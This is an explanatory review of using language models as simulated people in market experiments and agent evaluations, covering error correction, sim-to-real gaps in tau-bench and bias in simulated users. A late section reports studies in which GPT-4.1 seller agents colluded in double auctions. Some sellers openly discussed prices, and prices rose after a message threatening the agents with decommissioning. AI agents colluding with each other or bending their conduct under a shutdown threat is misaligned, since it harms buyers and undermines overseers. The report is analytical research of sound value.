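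Decision models had a clearer advantage in a field experiment in which applicants for call-centre work chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one at different wages. As the wage gap widened, the share of applicants choosing one job changed gradually. The four leading decision models reproduced this pattern, while the language models tended to switch abruptly from one job to the other. In a market, abrupt switching would make demand appear or vanish at a single price.

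Between a quarter and a third of the human applicants seem to have chosen at random, and hardly any of the models did. Saxena and colleagues removed this inattention before comparing the curves. But careless answers are part of how people behave in markets, as the typing errors in the forecasting experiments showed.

The comparison covers single choices, and a market would raise two further problems. In the games, the decision models chose among only ten ranges of numbers, which is too coarse for a price forecast that earns nothing if it is off by 7. A probability for each option also doesn't show whether the same people choose it each time. If 30% of traders sell in every round, they run out of shares if they are always the same traders but may not if the sellers change, so the price can develop differently.

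Speed is the strongest practical argument for decision models. Saxena and colleagues estimate that a simulation with 10,000 subjects and 50 periods would cost $3 to $9 and take 4.5 to 13.5 hours with one of the four leading models. With GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 4 Argon, the same simulation would cost $400 to $600 and take one to four days.

### Matching averages and matching effects

Researchers usually choose between repairs by checking which one makes the answers most like people's. This can lead them to the wrong repair if they want to know what a change in the rules would do. Suppose people bid 40 on average under an old rule and 42 under a new one, and simulated subjects bid 42 and 41. Both simulated averages are within 2 points of the human ones, but the new rule lowers the simulated average by 1 and raises the human average by 2.

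*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) measured both kinds of accuracy on the same answers. It used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku each used people's profiles to predict their beliefs, actions and support for policies.

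The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100, about the same as those of two statistical regressions. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the two kinds of error had a correlation of only 0.10. The regressions had an advantage because they learned from human answers to the same questions, so the weak correlation is more informative than the size of the gap.

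Li and Ji then looked for the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had seen no message, as a researcher without experimental results would do. That prompt, which showed the model examples from similar respondents, made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. A prompt that had the model reason from a psychological theory made the estimates more accurate in eight of nine, but a researcher who chose prompts only by how well they matched those people's answers would not reliably have picked it.

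This is partly because the models tied people's actions too closely to their beliefs. The correlation between the two was 0.11 among people and 0.39 in the simulated answers, and it rose further with both improved prompts. The three models were small and already old when Li and Ji published, and the topic was not a market. Still, the finding applies directly to tuning market simulations, where researchers have often picked the settings that produced prices most like those in human markets.

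A simulated effect can also be wrong because the treatment changed more than the researcher intended. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, point out that a short persona leaves most of a person undefined, and the model fills in the rest from everything in the prompt, including the treatment. Their example is a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach uses technical language, the model may start to answer as a serious athlete would. The two treatments are then tested on different simulated people, even though the persona is the same.

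The same thing could happen in an auction experiment. Suppose experienced bidders bid 50 and beginners bid 70 under any rules. If the model plays an experienced bidder 80% of the time when given a description of a clock auction, but only 40% of the time when given a description of a sealed-bid auction, the average bids will be 54 and 62. The clock auction will appear to lower bids by 8, although neither type of bidder bids any differently in it.

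Random assignment prevents this in a human experiment by giving both treatments the same mix of bidders on average. To detect it in a simulation, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated subjects about something the treatment cannot change, such as their age or, in this example, their years of experience. If the answers differ between treatments, the treatment has changed who the subjects are. Lin and colleagues found such shifts in several major families of models.

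To reduce the bias, they collect these answers under both treatments, pick one at random for each subject, and add it to that subject's persona before running both treatments again. This helped when the added trait was relevant to both the treatment and the outcome. Less relevant traits helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) notes that stating a trait may also fail to keep it fixed, because a model can repeat its persona correctly and still make choices that don't match it.

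A simulated effect may match the human one because the model remembers the original experiment. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model recognised one of the two source experiments in all 20 attempts.

Hullman and colleagues give two conditions that a researcher would need to establish before using simulated answers without correction. The model must not have trained on the kind of experiment in question, and its errors must not be related to anything the analysis measures, such as which treatment a subject received. The second condition is almost impossible to verify without the human data the simulation was supposed to replace. High accuracy isn't enough. In a demonstration they cite, a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, but 95% confidence intervals based on its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

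### Subtracting the error

The alternative is to collect some human answers and use them to correct the simulation. Suppose 10,000 simulated subjects, each with a different profile, value an item at 50 on average. The researcher then recruits 100 people and also simulates an answer from each person's profile. For these 100 people, the simulated answers average 52 and the human answers average 45, which is 7 lower. Subtracting 7 from 50 gives a corrected estimate of 43.

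The estimate differs from the human average of 45 because the simulation suggests that these 100 people value the item slightly more than the wider population does. The human answers reveal the model's average error, so the correction works even if the model is inaccurate. However, the 100 people must be a random sample of the population of interest, or the researcher must know how they differ from it.

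Whether the result is more precise than the human average depends on how well the simulation predicts which people give high answers and which give low ones. If it predicts them badly, subtracting the full difference adds noise. Newer methods therefore adjust the human average by only part of the difference:

corrected estimate = human average − λ × (simulated average on paired cases − simulated average on all cases)

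With λ = 1, this is 45 − (52 − 50) = 43, as before. With λ = 0, it is the human average of 45, and the simulation has no influence. The best λ depends on the correlation between human and simulated answers. The table assumes that both sets of answers have a standard deviation of 20 and that the number of simulated subjects is very large. The average of 100 human answers alone then has a standard error of 2.0.

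| Correlation | Standard error with λ = 1 | Standard error with the best λ | Number of people this is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 526 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 133 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 104 |
| 0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 100 |

The last column is 100/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.2, millions of simulated answers add only as much information as four more people would.

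In practice, the gains have been small. Hullman and colleagues cite a study that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined estimate was as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35 between human and simulated decisions. In another study, which used 100 human answers from each of two large surveys, the gain was at most 14%. Better models could raise these figures, but only up to a point, because people often answer the same question differently on different days.

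Correcting a simulated comparison of two rules requires human answers under both. If the researcher measures an error of 7 under the old rule and subtracts it from the results for both rules, the 7 cancels out and the estimated effect doesn't change. Any difference in error between the rules therefore remains in full. This limits the method most for rules that nobody has tried on people, where simulation is most attractive, because there are no human answers to correct with.

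### Why correcting answers does not correct a market

In a survey, one person's answer doesn't affect the next person's question. In a market, each answer helps to set the price, and the price then appears in everyone's next prompt. The two forecasting markets with an equilibrium of 60 show how much this matters. Suppose every simulated subject forecasts the last price plus 0.5, where people would forecast the last price. An error of 0.5 looks negligible, but it has very different consequences in the two markets:

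| Market | Where the price settles without the error | Where it settles with the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative feedback | 60 | 59.8 |
| Positive feedback | 60 | 70 |

The market halves the forecasting error under negative feedback and multiplies it by 20 under positive feedback. The positive-feedback effect builds slowly, with a price that starts at 60 reaching about 66 after 20 rounds and 69 after 50. Uncertainty about the correction is multiplied too, so a researcher who knows the forecasting error only to within 0.25 can predict the price at which the positive-feedback market settles only to within 5.

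Subtracting 0.5 from every forecast before the program sets the price works in this example only because the error is always 0.5. In practice, simulated subjects make different errors in different situations. For example, a model that follows trends too strongly makes almost no error while the price is flat and a large one while it is rising. A researcher who measured the error in a calm market would therefore subtract too little in a boom. The simulation may also reach situations that no human group has been in, such as a price of 900 after seven rounds, and then there are no human forecasts from which to measure the error.

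Correcting the average also leaves the spread unchanged. If three people bid 23, 43 and 63 in a first-price auction and three simulated bidders all bid 50, subtracting 7 from each simulated bid gives the right average of 43. But the highest bid sets the price, so the seller receives 63 from the people and 43 from the corrected simulation.

A researcher could instead correct the outcome of the whole market, such as its average price or the height of its bubble. Each market then counts as one observation, however many people trade in it. The 2008 bubble experiment, for example, provides only six observations, and they vary widely.

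If all the markets follow the same rules, this correction does not improve the estimate. The simulation has no information about which human groups will have large bubbles and which small ones, so the correlation is zero and the best estimate is the human average. The simulation can add information only if the markets differ in ways it can respond to, such as the dividend, the number of traders or the length of the experiment. A researcher could then follow Manning and Horton by defining a large family of markets, running a random sample of them with people, and using the results to measure how well the simulation predicts the rest. Manning and Horton needed only three people per game on average, but each market in such a sample would need a full group of traders.

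## What this means for evaluations that use simulated people

To test an AI agent that handles returns for an online shop, developers need it to talk to customers. Recruiting people for every new version is slow and expensive, so many developers have a language model play the customer.

τ-bench, a widely used test from 2024, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The simulated customer receives a description of what it wants, such as returning an air purifier. The agent receives the company's policies and tools for searching and changing a database. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct final state.

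Models also play other roles in tests. *VISTA* (2026) provides simulated users for testing shopping and education agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, fills a whole test market with simulated buyers and sellers. Hansen and Lee used simulated traders to study financial stability.

A simulated customer is a substitute for a person, so any difference between the two can affect the agent's score.

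### The same agent with real customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent and either 451 people or 31 language models as the customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in 77.8% with the most favourable model, so it failed about 40% less often with that model. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

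The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. GPT-4o used polite words in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% for people. Simulated customers also tended to give details before the agent asked for them. In the air purifier task, a person answered in fragments and took eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three.

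*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an older agent, GPT-4o, on the retail tasks. The agent's score depended on which model played the customer, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The comparison with people used 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, in the agent's five runs with simulated customers. The simulated average was therefore 50% by design. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%, but the difference is small partly because larger differences between tasks cancel out. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

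Task selection may explain part of the first gap. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so some tasks probably looked harder than they were. Selection can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because the simulated average over all 115 tasks was about 68%, and chance would tend to move the success rates on these tasks up towards that average. But with three tasks at each level, one unusual task can make a large difference.

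The agent also worked better for some groups than others, succeeding with 50.6% of White participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulation's estimates of these success rates were off by an average of 12 percentage points across the difficulty levels for the first group and 20 for the second.

The failures also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people. People more often caused the failure themselves, for example by misunderstanding the task or completing only part of it. A developer who saw only the simulated failures might spend too little time helping confused customers. However, the participants were acting out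 shopping problems they had been given, and customers with problems of their own may be less confused.

### Making the simulated customer more realistic

A less cooperative simulated customer will usually lower the agent's score, but a lower score is not always closer to the one the agent gets with real people. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work by Naous and colleagues, who trained models on real users' messages and found that assistants performed substantially worse with these simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested four models trained to simulate users or sound human, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. They attribute this mainly to the four models struggling to follow complex role-playing instructions.

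They also tried to improve the prompt by telling GPT-5 mini, on 50 tasks, to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. The model became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. The average gap between simulated and human success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

A simulator that resembled people less closely overall could still predict the agent's results well. Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined six measures of similarity to people, covering both behaviour and results, into an index from 0 to 100. DeepSeek V3.1 scored highest at 76, while one group of people compared with another scored 93. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60. But when success rates were compared by level of difficulty, the agent's rates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet were as close to its rates with people as its rates with different groups of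 people were to each other. A developer who picked the simulator with the highest index would therefore have missed one of the best predictors of the agent's success.

Whether the agent succeeded is also open to dispute, because people considered it successful in 71% of the conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failures. Having simulated customers rate the agent doesn't solve this problem, because they rate the quality of the conversation too generously. For example, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the length of the scale.

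### How a ranking can reverse

A developer choosing between two agents may not need their exact scores. If simulated people produce the same proportional error in both scores, the better agent still ranks higher. The ranking can be wrong when the size of the error depends on what the agent does.

Suppose two agents bargain over a surplus of 100. Agent A offers the other side 20 and agent B offers 40. With these invented acceptance rates, the simulation picks the wrong agent:

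| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps if the other side accepts | 80 | 60 |
| Simulated counterparts accept | 95% | 98% |
| Average earnings in the simulation | 76 | 59 |
| People accept | 50% | 95% |
| Average earnings with people | 40 | 57 |

The 50% acceptance rate is plausible, since people in the ultimatum game often reject offers this low. The simulation gets agent B almost exactly right, and nearly all of its error is on the low offer. It wouldn't have to be very accurate to rank the agents correctly, because agent A comes out ahead only if more than about 71% to 74% of its offers are accepted. If simulated counterparts instead accepted both offers a tenth less often than people do, agent A would earn 36 and agent B would earn 51, which is the correct ranking.

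*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well simulated users rank real agents. The study used 351 recorded sessions in which people worked with an agent to make things such as web apps and games. Six simulators replayed these sessions with nine agents, and a judge model labelled each reaction as, for example, acceptance, correction or rejection. The researchers ranked the agents by these reactions and compared the result with a ranking based on about 1,000 other real sessions per agent.

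They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Nine agents form 36 pairs. The simulator with the highest tau, 0.67, ran on GPT-5 mini and put about 30 pairs in the right order and 6 in the wrong order. The simulator with the best overall score ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and had a tau of 0.44, or about 26 pairs right and 10 wrong. Some of the misplaced pairs may be agents that people liked almost equally. But the same judge model labelled both the real and the simulated reactions, so its biases could make the agreement look better than it is.

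In one of their examples, a simulated user missed a difference between agents. The user asked for a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files, while another delivered only text prompts for creating the images elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

Common checks on simulators can miss a bias towards one agent. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told a simulated user to excuse one agent's mistakes, and the evaluation methods from four earlier studies all missed this bias. The team's own method detected it, but could barely tell biased sets of sessions from unbiased ones when only a tenth of the replaceable sessions were biased.

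A simulation can also mislead a developer about whether a feature works. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested two methods of learning a user's writing style from their edits. When GPT-4o played the users, both methods beat a non-learning system after a single article. Among 30 people, only one method improved significantly between the first article and the last. Only eight people used that method, and they mostly cut sentences without rewriting them. The human sample is too small to show that the other method doesn't work, but a developer who relied on the simulation would have been too confident in that method.

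### When models are the right subjects

In *Magentic Marketplace*, the models act as agents for customers and businesses. A customer's agent receives a request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. It searches for businesses, questions their agents, compares proposals and pays. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

Bansal and colleagues found that the customers' agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. They also found that raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced the customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

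These results can be useful without a human comparison. If people send such agents to shop for them, the agents' habits will affect the real market, whether or not people share those habits. The test does have to use the models that people will deploy, in realistic proportions and under the platform's real rules. The models in this test all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may behave differently.

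The trading rules strongly affect efficiency. Using the same four models, values and costs each time, Chupilkin found an average efficiency of 89% in call markets, 72% in double auctions and 56% when buyers and sellers bargained in pairs.

Even when agents do the trading, they do it for people. The requests in *Magentic Marketplace* were synthetic, so the experiment can't show what people would ask for, whether they would be happy with the purchase or how often they would overrule the agent. If a person buys from a business's agent without an agent of their own, a simulated buyer is again a substitute for a person, and its behavior needs to be compared with that of real buyers.

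### Collusion or failure to reach equilibrium

Even when a model is the right subject, researchers can misread its behaviour by applying a standard developed for people. A dispute over whether language models collude is about this problem.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) created markets with five sellers, whose cost was $80 a unit, and five buyers, who valued a unit at $100. Each trader could post one price per round for 30 rounds. They defined collusion as open or tacit coordination between sellers, combined with prices above the competitive level, which they took to be $90. As an example of tacit coordination, they gave one-cent price cuts in a stalled market, which a seller could use to signal a wish to cooperate.

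The sellers in these conditions were copies of GPT-4.1:

| Condition | Average trading price |
| --- | --- |
| Sellers can't send messages | $87.71 |
| Sellers can send each other messages | $90.52 |
| Messages, with an overseer watching for collusion | $86.24 |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 |

Struski and colleagues reply that a high price indicates collusion only if models that don't collude would reach equilibrium. Their own simulated traders often failed to reach it, and they moved in one-cent steps in a market where they couldn't send messages. Such steps are hard to distinguish from anchoring on the prices that other traders had already posted.

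The design of the disputed market strengthens this reply. At any price between $80 and $100, five buyers want a unit and five sellers offer one, so $90 is the midpoint of a range of competitive prices. The average of $90.52 is well inside that range, and its 95% confidence interval includes $90. Sellers who could exchange messages also earned less in total than those who could not ($451 compared with $613), although the confidence intervals overlap. If these totals cover all five sellers, $451 represents roughly 43 trades out of a possible 150, which looks more like traders holding out too long than a successful cartel.

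Chupilkin's experiment also produced high prices without an obvious conspiracy. In one of his markets, only buyers could post prices, and each seller could only accept or refuse a bid. Prices still ended up above the competitive range, and sellers received about 86% of the gains from trade.

Agrawal and colleagues looked at sellers' messages and written plans as well as prices. The plans contained more signs of coordination when sellers could exchange messages, and some sellers openly discussed prices with each other. Failing to reach equilibrium doesn't explain those messages. There is good evidence that the models tried to coordinate, but weaker evidence that their coordination raised prices.

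The large increase under pressure is also ambiguous. The chief executive's message told each seller that management was tracking its average price and would decommission it if its profit margins were too low. As Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge, even a seller acting alone would have a reason to hold out for a higher price after reading that.

The market without messages is a useful control, but sellers there could still see each other's prices and respond to them. A better control would make coordination pointless and change nothing else. One model seller could face four programs that replay prices recorded in an ordinary market, and be told in its prompt that those prices are fixed in advance. The seller could still anchor on its rivals' prices but would have nobody to signal to. If it kept asking high prices and cutting them by a cent, neither habit would be evidence of collusion. If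 it became more competitive, that would support the claim that sellers in the ordinary market were coordinating. The market should also have a single competitive price, as Smith's did, so that "too high" has a clear meaning.

### How much human evidence each use needs

| Use | What simulated people must get right | Human check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding bugs | The instructions for their role | A developer reads each failed conversation |
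| Ranking designs | The differences between the designs | People try the leading designs on some of the tasks |
| Estimating the size of an effect | Enough to make the estimate more precise after correction | A random sample of users under every condition |
| Certifying safety among people | Rare and extreme behaviour | Many sessions with the groups who will use the system, then monitoring after release |

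Finding bugs requires the least realism. If an agent refunds the wrong order, the bug is real even if the customer was unusually polite. But the simulated customer must stick to its role. *UserProxyBench* (2026) points out that a simulated user spoils the test if it leaks information, invents facts or stops early, and scores these faults separately from the agent's performance. Reading the conversation is usually enough to tell whether the agent or the simulated customer caused a failure. Finding a bug is much stronger evidence than finding none, because people may trigger failures that simulated customers never do.

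For rankings, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. In the bargaining example, about 50 people per agent would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting that agent B earns more. If the true difference were 5 instead of 17, with the same variation in earnings, the test would need more than ten times as many people. Developers should therefore save most of their human sessions for top-ranked agents that perform similarly.

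A claim such as "the agent resolves 78% of requests" needs human data from the start. A random sample of users can correct the simulated average, as in the earlier example of 100 people and 10,000 simulated subjects. If the claim is about an improvement, the sample must cover each version of the agent. If it is about fairness, the sample must cover each group of users, because a single average would not show the dialect gap in τ-bench.

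Tests with simulated people can expose dangerous failures, but passing them doesn't show that a system is safe with real people. Even human tests provide limited assurance about rare failures. If 300 independent sessions with people produce no harmful failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 sessions without a failure, and the result applies only to similar users and tasks. When a failure could seriously hurt someone, developers can't ethically collect all of this evidence by trial and error, so they also need technical safeguards and a gradual release.

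Tests of financial stability are harder still, because the human check requires many whole markets of people, not just many individual users. The simulated traders may also be too calm. If they never herd, or always keep the price near the fundamental value, a trading agent will pass the test without facing a panic or a bubble. Struski and colleagues argue that researchers should check economic simulations against human and theoretical benchmarks where these exist. For a trading agent, that would mean putting it into matched markets, some with simulated traders and others with human traders, as the τ-bench studies did with customers, and comparing how much it changes the price swings in each.
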